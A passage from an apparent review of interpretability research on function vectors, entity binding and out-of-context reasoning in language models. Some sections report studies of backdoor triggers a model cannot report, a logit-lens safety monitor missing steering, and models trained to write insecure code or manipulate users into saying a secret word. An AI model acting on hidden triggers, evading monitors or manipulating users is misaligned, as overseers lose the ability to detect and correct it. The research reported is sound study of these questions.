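In 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Yan and colleagues compared familiar word tasks with variants that changed the word or its answer in an unnatural way. The hidden states for the variants again overlapped little with the familiar tasks' vectors, with Gemma 3 4B a partial exception. Yan and colleagues did not intervene on these models, so it is uncertain whether language models use separate directions to learn new tasks.

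Some tasks may have no fixed vector. In another experiment, each task was a string of 20 balanced brackets scattered among random symbols. Where a bracket had to match one much earlier, the task and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state. The model was encoding the whole string of brackets so far, so its state did not settle on one vector for the task.

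### The same relation in another format

Todd and colleagues found that FVs work in ordinary sentences, which suggests that they represent a relation regardless of the prompt's form. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations, including antonyms, translation, and cause to effect. They presented each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English.

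Function vectors (FVs) from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal for the same relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, FVs for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. Much of each vector therefore reflected the type of question.

The researchers then looked for attention heads that encode the relation in every format. They used representational similarity analysis, which involves no intervention. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of prompts and measured how well the similarities tracked whether the two prompts shared a relation. They called the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. In four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten heads for concept vectors and the top ten for FVs shared at most one head, though both types were in similar layers.

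Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors' effects using prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two English-to-French translations. In one case, the first three examples were antonyms and the query was "salty". Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, when they added an antonym vector.

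| Format that supplied the antonym vector | With the FV | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (the start of "sucré"), +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

In the other relations and models, concept vectors were also more consistent across formats, but FVs usually had a larger effect when the formats matched. Concept vectors did almost nothing in prompts without examples. They can strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests, but only FVs seem able to introduce one. The researchers propose, but did not test, that concept heads might detect the relation that FV heads then apply, or might form an independent backup.

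Heads chosen without a causal test can still produce an effective vector. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) ranked heads by how far their outputs differed from those predicted by the model's average attention over a large body of text. Vectors built from the top heads triggered tasks about as well as those built from heads chosen by patching. Concept vectors may be weak because their heads keep only what is common to every format, and the model may also need information about the form its answer should take.

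### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the right answer can be seen forming in a model's middle layers when a function vector makes the model give that answer. It used 12 tasks and six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B). Each task had eight prompt templates, such as "The capital of X is" and "capital(X) =". Applying the vector from each template to the other seven gave 56 pairs per task in each model, or 4,032 in total.

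Unlike the vectors of Todd and colleagues, each of Nadaf's is the average hidden state after 15 correct examples minus the average after 15 incorrect ones. Nadaf counted steering as successful if it gave the right answer more than 10% of the time, and counted the answer as readable if the logit lens, applied to the model without the vector, ranked it in the top ten at some layer for more than 10% of queries.

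Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 passed both tests and one failed both. Steering worked in ten where the answer wasn't readable, and failed in three where it was. The base Llama model gave the right capital 88% of the time with the vector, but the logit lens found the capital for at most 5.6% of countries.

Because the logit lens can miss information, the later conference version of *Steerable but Not Decodable* also tested trained decoders. A version of the lens with a learned correction for each layer recovered the answer in only one of 14 cases where the original lens could not. A small non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of ten such cases.

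The scoring may account for part of the gap. A steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, whereas Nadaf checked the lens at only one position. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, yet even after steering it showed the capital in at most 7.8% of cases in the base Llama model. Many of the correct capitals must therefore have come later in the output or begun with a different token from the one Nadaf was looking for. The first-letter task, which had the largest gap, is also easy to pass when any of the first few tokens can count, since repeating "apple" produces an "a".

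Steering also affected the models' hidden states differently. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, adding the vector for an object's colour raised the logit lens's score from 1.2% to 91.8% with one template. In the Llama and Gemma models, steering on the tasks with unreadable answers left the lens's score almost unchanged. Nadaf suggests that the vectors in those models redirect attention or MLP layers without writing the answer in a form the output layer can decode. If so, a safety monitor that relies on the logit lens could miss this kind of steering.

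Nadaf also found that vectors transferred about as well between different styles of template as within one style, which seems to conflict with the results of Opiełka and colleagues. But in all of Nadaf's templates the model has to produce the answer itself, while in multiple-choice prompts it has to produce a letter in brackets. Subtracting the state after incorrect examples may also remove the part of the vector that reflects format, since the correct and incorrect examples have the same format. Nadaf found that once the task was known, cosine similarity was almost no help in predicting whether a vector would transfer, so near-orthogonality alone doesn't show that two vectors do different things.

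Causing a behaviour, encoding a concept and being readable are therefore separate properties, and each needs its own test. They often occur together, as in most of Nadaf's cases. Han and colleagues found that the quality of a model's task encoding predicts how well it performs the task from examples.

### A vector that performs a different task

A vector can also improve accuracy on a task without representing that task. In a 2026 experiment, researchers extracted twelve vectors from Llama 3.2 3B, one for each shift of a month forward by 0 to 11 months. Models represent the months in a circle, but these vectors did not form one. A component common to all of them made up 80% to 95% of the vectors, which changed only slightly with the number of months. These changes were not just noise from extraction, since the vectors differed from each other 9 to 16 times as much as two extractions of the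 same vector did.

The researchers then repeated the extraction with examples that used only some of the months. When the examples used only September to December, the vectors passed three common checks: the model could do the task from the examples, separate halves of the data gave nearly identical vectors, and adding the vectors to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 8% to 26%.

But in 95% of cases, the model answered with a month next to the one in the query, however many months it was supposed to move. An adjacent month is the right answer for shifts of 1 and 11, which helped raise the average. So the researchers scored the vectors only on shifts of 2 to 10 months and subtracted the share of adjacent-month answers from the share of correct answers. The vectors from all twelve months scored +0.35, and those from September to December scored −0.94. Changing the layer or the strength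 of the injection didn't fix them.

The cause seems to be a lack of variety in the examples. Prompts drawn from all twelve months averaged about 8.6 different months, compared with 3.0 for the September-to-December prompts. Less variety made the task easier when the examples were in the prompt. Accuracy on the hardest shift rose from 38% with all twelve months to 83% with January to June. The check on the model's own performance therefore favoured the sets that produced the wrong vectors. These results come from one small model and one family of tasks, and only the method of Todd and colleagues produced vectors that could perform the intended shifts. Counting which wrong answers a vector produces would have exposed the problem without running the model again.

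## How does a model track which attribute belongs to which entity in a text?

Most of the relations discussed so far link things that a model learned about in training, but a text can also state new ones. For example, a prompt might contain the sentences "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." Asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok". It can recall the capital of Thailand from training, but it has to get the link between Bob and Thailand from the text. The model has to represent that link in its hidden states and keep it separate from the link between Alice and France. Researchers call this the binding problem.

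The model must record who lives where, because the same four names could also appear in a text in which Bob lives in Paris. Enrichment at "Bob" can't supply this link, because "Thailand" comes later in the text.

### A shared tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model marks each pair with a tag, which they call a binding ID. "Alice" and "France" get tag 0, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get tag 1. To find out where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. In their account, the tags are vectors that the model adds to the hidden states:

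state at entity e in pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

state at attribute a in pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) and f_A(a) represent the words themselves, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the tags. An entity and its attribute can have different tag vectors, as long as later layers treat them as a match. The tags depend only on k, so "Carol" in Alice's place would get the same tag.

Two predictions follow from this account. The first, factorizability, is that each state contains its own word and tag but nothing else that affects the answer. Suppose another text begins "Carol lives in the capital of Italy". Replacing the state at "France" with the state at "Italy" should then make the model answer "Rome" for Alice, because both countries have tag 0. The second, position independence, is that moving the states to other positions in the text shouldn't change the answers if the model finds the country by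 its tag.

Feng and Steinhardt tested both predictions on LLaMA 30B, and patching changed the answers as factorizability predicts. This model applies position information inside its attention layers and doesn't store it in the residual stream, so they could test position independence by changing a state's apparent position without changing its contents. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people changed almost nothing. Swapping those of the two countries had a small effect, because a country became more likely as an answer when it appeared later, whichever person the question was about. They corrected for this bias when they measured accuracy.

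### Exchanging the tags

A more direct test changes the tags and leaves the words alone. The researchers couldn't isolate a single tag, but they could estimate the difference between two. They averaged the states of countries in second place and of countries in first place over 500 samples, and subtracted:

Δ = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

Adding this to the state at "France" gives

f_A(France) + b_A(0) + Δ = f_A(France) + b_A(1)

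so "France" now has the tag that matches Bob. Subtracting Δ from the state at "Thailand" gives it the tag that matches Alice. The same procedure works for the people's tags. Exchanging the tags of either the countries or the people should reverse the answers, and exchanging both should restore them. The table shows how often the model answered in line with the original text.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
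|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and people | 97% | 99% |
| Countries and people, using random vectors | 97% | 100% |

The random vectors were as long as the real differences, so the reversal doesn't come merely from disturbing the hidden states.

Tags also transfer between tasks. In texts with three people and three countries, the researchers removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance. They then added tags from other tasks. Tags from lists of people and the foods they like raised accuracy to 80%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 31% for random vectors. Tags from sentences like "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" raised it to 87%. These sentences name everyone before any country, so a tag can't simply mark that a person and a country are in the same clause.

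Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, but not in a multiple-choice task whose prompt listed the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review. They patched in states from a prompt with the letters swapped, so that "Negative" had the letter A. Replacing only the states at the end of "Negative" and at the space after it was almost enough to make the model use the new letters. Those tokens are the same in both prompts, and "Negative" comes first in both, so its binding ID should also be the same. The state at "Negative" must therefore have contained the letter itself, which the researchers call direct binding.

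### Tags as order of mention

The exchange experiment shows that the tags matter, but it doesn't show what they represent. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags largely encode order of mention. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, then asked what one of the boxes contained. One list began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers, the states at the box's letter varied along one main direction with the box's position in the list.

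The researchers then pushed the state at "Z" along this direction in equal steps. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "stone" after one step and to "map" after two. Further steps gave "map" again, then the fifth, sixth and seventh objects, "string", "watch" and "meat". The model skipped the fourth, "coat". Dai and colleagues suggest that each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so one step may stay within a range or jump over the next.

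This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that many weighted sums of tags also work as tags, provided that the two pairs' tags are far enough apart. When the tags were close together, LLaMA 13B was right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two countries. Order of mention is also compatible with position independence, because moving a state that already encodes "second" to another position doesn't change what it encodes.

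### Three ways to find the answer

If the tags encode order, the model could answer a question about Bob by working out that he was in the second pair and retrieving the second country. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this method becomes unreliable in longer lists, where models combine it with two others. They separated the three using pairs of prompts that list what four people love and then ask about one of them. For example:

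| First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |
| Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |

The researchers ran the model on the prompt about what Ann loves and saved the state at the final token, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. They then patched this state into the model's run on the prompt about what Tim loves. The model's answer to the second prompt depends on what information the saved state contains.

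| Mechanism | Information in the saved state | Answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The answer is in the second pair | "jam" |
| Lexical | The answer is in the pair with "Ann" | "ale" |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | "pie" |
| None of these | Nothing that affects the answer | "tea" |

The lexical mechanism is the most intuitive, but it doesn't work for every question. It works for "What does Ann love?" because "Ann" comes before "ale", so the state at "ale" can contain "Ann". It fails for "Who loves ale?" because the answer is "Ann", and the state at "Ann" can't contain a word that comes later. The model can instead store a pointer to "Ann" at "ale". When "ale" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer and follows it to "Ann". This mechanism is called reflexive because the pointer leads back to the word it came from.

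In this example, a pointer to "pie" gives the same result as the word "pie" itself. To distinguish them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used saved states whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the receiving prompt. The model did not answer "cod", which suggests that the state contained a pointer whose target was missing from the prompt. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it could name a word absent from the prompt.

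The experiments covered nine Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism alone largely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but it explained only about 20% of answers for the middle groups. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one the positional mechanism indicated. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism mattered most when it came first.

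Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise this in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w_pos N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex [i = l] + w_ref [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest when p is near the middle of the list. Each expression in square brackets equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w set the strength of each mechanism, and the lexical and reflexive weights depend on the group's place in the list.

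When fitted to Gemma 2 2B, the formula reproduced the model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Putting all the probability on group p scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. Much of the gap between 0.95 and 0.44 comes from assuming that the positional signal is exact. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for.

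In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms indicate the same group and reinforce each other. Earlier experiments may also have made the positional mechanism look more reliable than it is, because in a text with two pairs, every pair is first or last. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) confirms the pattern in Gemma 2 2B, where the positional mechanism works well at both ends of a list and much less well in the middle. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds separate order and lexical components in the vectors that attention heads compare. The lexical mechanism also resembles direct binding, in that one state holds information about its partner's identity.

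### Following a pointer through a story

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole process in a harder task. In their stories, Bob might fill one opaque container with beer and Carla another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The task is to determine what one of them believes a container holds. The correct answer is "unknown" if the other person filled it, so the model has to bind each drink to both a person and a container.

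The researchers describe the mechanism as a series of lookbacks. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a tag. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the payload, which is information that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to the later token.

Suppose the question is about Carla and the container she filled. The final token receives the order tags of both, and the model uses them to find the matching tags at "coffee". This lookback retrieves only the drink's order tag, meaning "second drink". The model then uses that tag in another lookback to retrieve the word "coffee".

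To test this, Prakash and colleagues used two stories. The answer to the first was "tea", the first drink it mentioned. The second story mentioned "beer" and then "coffee", and its answer was "coffee". They patched the final token's state from the first story into the second. In Llama 3 70B, patching after layer 56 produced "tea", so the state contained the word by then. Patching between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", which was not the correct answer to either question. At those layers, the state must have carried the information "first drink", which the model then looked up in the second story.

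When a sentence establishes that Bob can observe Carla, the model has to attribute Carla's knowledge to Bob. The researchers found that the model creates another tag at this sentence and uses it for a further lookback. Between layers 24 and 31, patching either the sentence or the later tokens alone had little effect, but patching both changed the answer, as one would expect if the address and the pointer have to match. The researchers are less sure what this lookback retrieves, but their evidence suggests that it is Carla's order tag.

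Prakash and colleagues also report results for Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. However, their main stories have only two characters, so the results don't show how well the mechanism works for entities in the middle of a long list.

### Turning bindings into statements

Binding IDs also let researchers read a text's facts out of the hidden states. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built four linear probes for Tulu 2 13B, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Given a token's hidden state, the country probe returns a country, or nothing if no country scores above a threshold. A separate measure, derived from the model's second derivatives, estimates how well the binding IDs of two tokens match.

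The method first finds all the names in the text. For every country, occupation and food, it then picks the name with the best-matching tag. From "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." it produces LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). This avoids training a separate probe for every combination of person and attribute.

The researchers scored the probes with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of statements found in both the text and the probes' output by the number found in either. If a text contains six statements and the probes produce five of them plus one error, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. The probes were trained on simple templates but also worked on short stories and their Spanish translations, where their scores were within 10% of those from asking the model directly.

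The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers in three situations designed to mislead it: prompt injections (instructions planted in the text), backdoors (trained responses to a trigger) and questions that invite gender stereotypes. In these cases the model often seems to have bound the facts correctly but given an answer that didn't match them. Similarly, the attribute lens often recovered a true fact while the model was repeating a false one.

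Feng and colleagues infer the relation from the type of attribute, since a country in their texts is always where someone lives, so their method couldn't distinguish the two countries in "Alice was born in Laos and lives in Peru". *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies texts of this kind, such as one that gives the birth city and current city of both Sean and Jose. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the states at the city names form a rough grid. One direction encodes which person the city belongs to, and another encodes how the city is related to that person. If Jose is the second person and "lives in" is the second relation, his current city is in cell (2, 2).

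When the researchers moved a city's state away from its cell, the model became less likely to give that city as the answer. Disturbing the states within the grid also lowered accuracy, but disturbing them in random directions had little effect. In a test where the text might describe a CEO as female, the researchers could read the person's number from the state at "female" with 94% accuracy, higher than the earlier probes' average, even when the text contradicted the stereotype.

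The grid gives each relation a number, such as "second relation", so turning a cell into a triple requires a further step to name the relation. The numbers also partly reflect meaning, because relations with similar meanings get similar positions. The main texts were synthetic, and the researchers could identify the grid in a dataset of real documents only when the text resembled their training examples.

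### What makes binding IDs develop

Binding IDs must develop during training, since no one programs them into a language model. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied this by training small networks from scratch. Each input had the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", to which the answer is "tall", but with arbitrary tokens in new combinations as the entities and attributes. After training, Li and Webb swapped the binding IDs and measured the flip rate, or how often the answer changed to the other attribute.

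The flip rate was 100% with varied data but 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens. When the researchers trained networks on data in which each token was always an entity or always an attribute, then reversed the roles in testing, the flip rate was 44%. When the data are less varied, a network can rely more on what it has learned about particular tokens.

The effect was stronger in another task, where the network had to infer from one example whether to repeat the first or second token of a pair. The flip rate was close to zero with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks gave the right answers but had a flip rate of only 5%. Training on ten rules instead of two raised it to 95%. Training for much longer on the two rules also raised it sharply. A network can therefore learn a shortcut first and later replace it with a more general method.

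Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than the network's architecture. An MLP network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100% on the binding task. But each pair in this task always occupies the same positions, which makes binding much easier than in ordinary text, where an attribute may come several sentences after its entity. The networks were also small, and in the rule task they developed only some of the mechanisms that other researchers have found in large language models.

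### What binding failures look like

When a model binds incorrectly, it usually gives an answer that is in the text but belongs to a different entity. Given a list of 20 people and their favourite foods, a model asked about the tenth person might name the ninth person's food. Such errors are hard to notice because the answer is the right type of word and appears in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mostly saw them after patching had put the three mechanisms in conflict, so they should be less common in ordinary prompts.

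These errors become more likely as texts get longer. When the researchers added up to 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. Almost no usable positional signal remained in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long text less reliably than information near either end. The positional mechanism was more effective in larger Qwen models, so larger models may make fewer of these errors.

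Other failures arise when the facts change partway through a text. If Box A contains a peach and someone moves it to Box B, the original binding is out of date. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 70B for an up-to-date record of every box's contents and found no consistent one in the final token's state. The model might instead work out a box's contents only when asked about them. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) identifies a circuit that handles a single swap between boxes and preserves much of the full model's performance. The paper does not test several swaps in a row, or stories in which people add and remove objects.

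## Can a model state a function it learned only from scattered training examples?

In-context learning (ICL), such as working out where Bob lives, relies on information in the prompt. Learning a task is harder when each example is in a different training document and none are in the prompt. During fine-tuning (further training on a specialised dataset), one document might show that an unnamed function turns 19 into 6, and another, thousands of documents later, that it turns 30 into 10. Some models can then state that the function divides by 3 and rounds down.

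Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't appear in the prompt or the model's output. This includes two-hop questions that a model answers immediately, presumably by reasoning while it processes the question. When the evidence is scattered across training documents, some of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model learns a way to compress the data.

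### Acting on a fact that the prompt doesn't mention

In an early experiment, reported in *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on documents that stated the facts directly. The documents described seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. The test prompt named Pangolin and contained an ordinary question in English. To pass, the model had to reply in German, although no training document showed Pangolin doing so.

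The largest GPT-3 model passed 2% of the tests before fine-tuning and at most 6% after the researchers trained it on 300 identical copies of each description, a difference they attribute to noise. When they trained it on 300 paraphrases of each description instead, it passed 17%. Accuracy rose with model size. When the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, models had to combine two documents, and the best one passed 9%. Even small models could recall the descriptions when asked, so acting on them was harder than recalling them.

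The descriptions also affected what a model learned later. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to write film reviews as Pangolin, rewarding it slightly for positive reviews and much more for writing in German. The prompt didn't mention German. After 500 training steps, models previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time, while the others never discovered the larger reward.

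### Five tasks with an unstated answer

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that implied a fact without stating it. They then asked the models for the fact directly, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning.

| Task | What one document gives | What the model has to state | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction between "City 50337" and a known city | The city's real name | Right 56% of the time | Better |
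| Coins | One flip of a named coin | Whether its bias is 70% or 80% | Low accuracy, above baseline | About the same |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The function's definition | About 65% for x − 1, no success for x + 5 | Not tested |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions the data came from | Low accuracy, above baseline | Better on average |
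| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of one variable | 80% probability on the right value | Better on average |

In the locations task, one distance places the hidden city on a circle around a known city. A second usually narrows it to two points, and a third determines which one. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't simply name a close neighbour. GPT-3.5 learned to predict distances to new cities with an average error of 283 km. It also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the other four options came from neighbouring countries.

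The task was easier because the researchers stated in every prompt that the codes stood for real cities, which narrowed the possible answers. The hidden cities were also famous, such as Paris and Tokyo. When the researchers tried Ankara, GPT-3.5 favoured Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities.

The coins task requires a model to combine many documents, because each document reports one flip and telling a 70% bias from an 80% bias with 90% reliability takes at least 122. Every model preferred the answer "80%", but those trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly. The strength of this preference correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models, so the models had learned information about the bias that mostly didn't show in their answers.

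In the parity task, no document gives the value of any single variable, but the values can be inferred. For example, if A + B + C + D is odd and A + B + C + D + E is even, then E must be 1. GPT-3.5 scored 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The functions task in detail

The functions task used 19 simple functions, each with a random six-letter name. One training document read:

```
from functions import kwoats, adarnq
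out = kwoats(-75)
print(out)
```

Given the input −75, the model had to predict the output, −19. This fits a function that divides by 4 and rounds down, since −75/4 is −18.75, but it also fits x + 56, so the model needed several documents to identify the function. It trained on 96,000 documents, about half of which had this form. The rest used only eight of the 19 functions and combined them, for example by applying one to the output of another.

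After training, the researchers asked the model what a function computes and required the answer as a Python definition, such as "lambda n: n // 4". They checked each definition by running it on a range of inputs. None of the training documents asked for a definition.

A model might guess a common definition regardless of its training data, so the researchers also counted how often it gave the same definition when they asked about the other names. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time. The researchers didn't rely on the model before fine-tuning as a baseline because it often refused to answer, which would have made fine-tuning look more effective than it was.

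GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with those that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2. Similar functions sometimes gave very different results. The model did much better on x − 1 than on x + 5, and the researchers could not explain why. For x + 5, it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it had identified addition of a small number but not which number. In a separate run, the model could define functions with large constants, such as x + 883, which it is unlikely to have seen often before fine-tuning.

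The model could also run functions backwards. For x − 1, it could give −75 as an input that produces −76, although training had only shown inputs followed by outputs. Models that learn arbitrary facts in one direction often fail to recall them in the other, which is known as the reversal curse. Combining functions was harder. On functions it had never seen in combination, the model beat the baseline by 6 percentage points when it applied one after another and by 20 points when it added or subtracted their outputs.

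In these tests, the model can associate what it learns with a name such as "kwoats", but the mixture task removes the name. Each model trained on data from two of five functions, and nothing showed which function produced which document. The model learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but was much less successful at picking the right two functions from a list. The question included the opening of a training prompt with the outputs removed, so the prompt's format may have partly served as a name.

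### Does the inference happen during training?

Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the model infers nothing during training and instead recalls a few memorised examples when asked for a definition. They put up to 200 training documents into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned, and it essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. If the model can't find the answer with the documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to find it by silently recalling them. The argument is weaker for the functions task, where the examples in the prompt did raise performance above the baseline.

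The comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning is generally better than in-context learning, because the researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning and didn't let the model write out its reasoning about the examples, which people normally allow. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) reviews earlier methods in which models write down a rule from examples in a prompt and researchers test it on new inputs.

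GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on average in all four tasks given to both. On the coins, mixtures and parity tasks, it was no better at predicting the training data, so the improvement came from using what it had learned. However, OpenAI does not disclose how the two models differ, and Llama 3 had mixed results on parity. The 8-billion-parameter version was better at stating a variable's value, while the 70-billion-parameter version was better at using the value in some other tasks. All these models are much weaker than those of 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

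### Models that describe their own behaviour

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues applied the same idea to a model's own behaviour. They fine-tuned models to choose a gamble over a safe option, without ever labelling the choices as risky. When asked, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. A model trained to write code with security flaws could state that its code was insecure. Other models, trained to play a game in which they had to get the user to say a secret word, could give information about the word.

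One explanation is that the model has inspected its own behaviour. A simpler one is that fine-tuning strengthens a general concept, such as risk, which then affects everything the model writes, including its answers about itself. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts a later result from Betley's group that fits the simpler explanation. Training a model to give bird names from the 19th century made it act in general as if it were from the 19th century.

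### Fine-tuning as a constant vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for the simpler explanation inside Gemma 3 12B. They used a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W alone and trains a small addition called a LoRA adapter. In the smallest version, known as rank one, the output for an input x changes from Wx to

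Wx + (a · x)b

where a and b are trained vectors, leaving out a scaling constant. If a · x is about the same for every token, the adapter adds a constant vector.

Wang and colleagues used a larger adapter, which could have added vectors in many different directions. They recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training prompt and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the tasks they compared, nearly all the added vectors lay along one line. They then trained a single vector without an adapter, and it did as well as the adapter or better on the tests of out-of-context reasoning, apart from a task with a hidden trigger.

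They propose that the model already represents the relevant concept and that fine-tuning finds a vector that activates it. The logit lens supports this for a model trained to make safe choices, where the vector's top tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to insecure code and the secret-word game. The table shows how often fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models described the trained behaviour correctly.

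| Trained behaviour | Adapters in all layers | Rank-one adapter in one layer | One trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

Many questions ask for one word, such as whether the model writes "secure or insecure" code. A vector that makes "insecure" more likely could produce the right answer without any knowledge of the model's own behaviour. The vectors were also specific to each behaviour. Those for risk-taking and insecure code were nearly orthogonal, and swapping them gave only 10% to 22% correct descriptions, so the models don't seem to use one general mechanism for describing themselves.

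### Functions with no ready-made concept

The constant-vector account is easiest to believe for risk or Tokyo, because the model had a concept of each before fine-tuning. But Wang and colleagues found that a single vector let Gemma describe even 3x + 2, a function with no ordinary name. They added the vector only at the tokens of the function's codename, so it was constant for that name but not across the whole text. A model that learns 19 functions at once would need a different vector for each codename, which a layer could store in the same way as any other fact.

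A vector for 3x + 2 could combine "multiply by 3" and "add 2", which later layers then put together, so the model need not already have had a concept for the whole function. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the vector has these parts. GPT-3.5 might have defined x + 883 in a similar way, using only the concept of addition and a representation of the number. A harder case would be a function with no short description, such as an arbitrary table of inputs and outputs.

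In early layers, adding the difference between the model's hidden state for "London" and its hidden state for a codename made the codename stand for London, and the equivalent worked for functions. But the trained vectors for functions had very low cosine similarity with these differences, and retraining from a different random start produced quite different vectors. For Tokyo, the logit lens gave meaningless tokens. Many vectors can apparently have the same effect once later layers have processed them, so "the vector for Tokyo" may not be one particular direction.

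The researchers' fine-tuning method also mattered. Gemma could report almost nothing about the functions or cities when every layer had an adapter, but a single adapter in a well-chosen layer worked. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's service, whose method is not public, so it is uncertain whether those models also learned a constant vector.

In the task with a hidden trigger, the model had to take risks if the trigger was present and avoid them otherwise. With a trained constant vector, the model followed this rule almost perfectly, apparently because the vector changed what the final token attends to. But neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report that it had a trigger.

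### Training a model to report what it has learned

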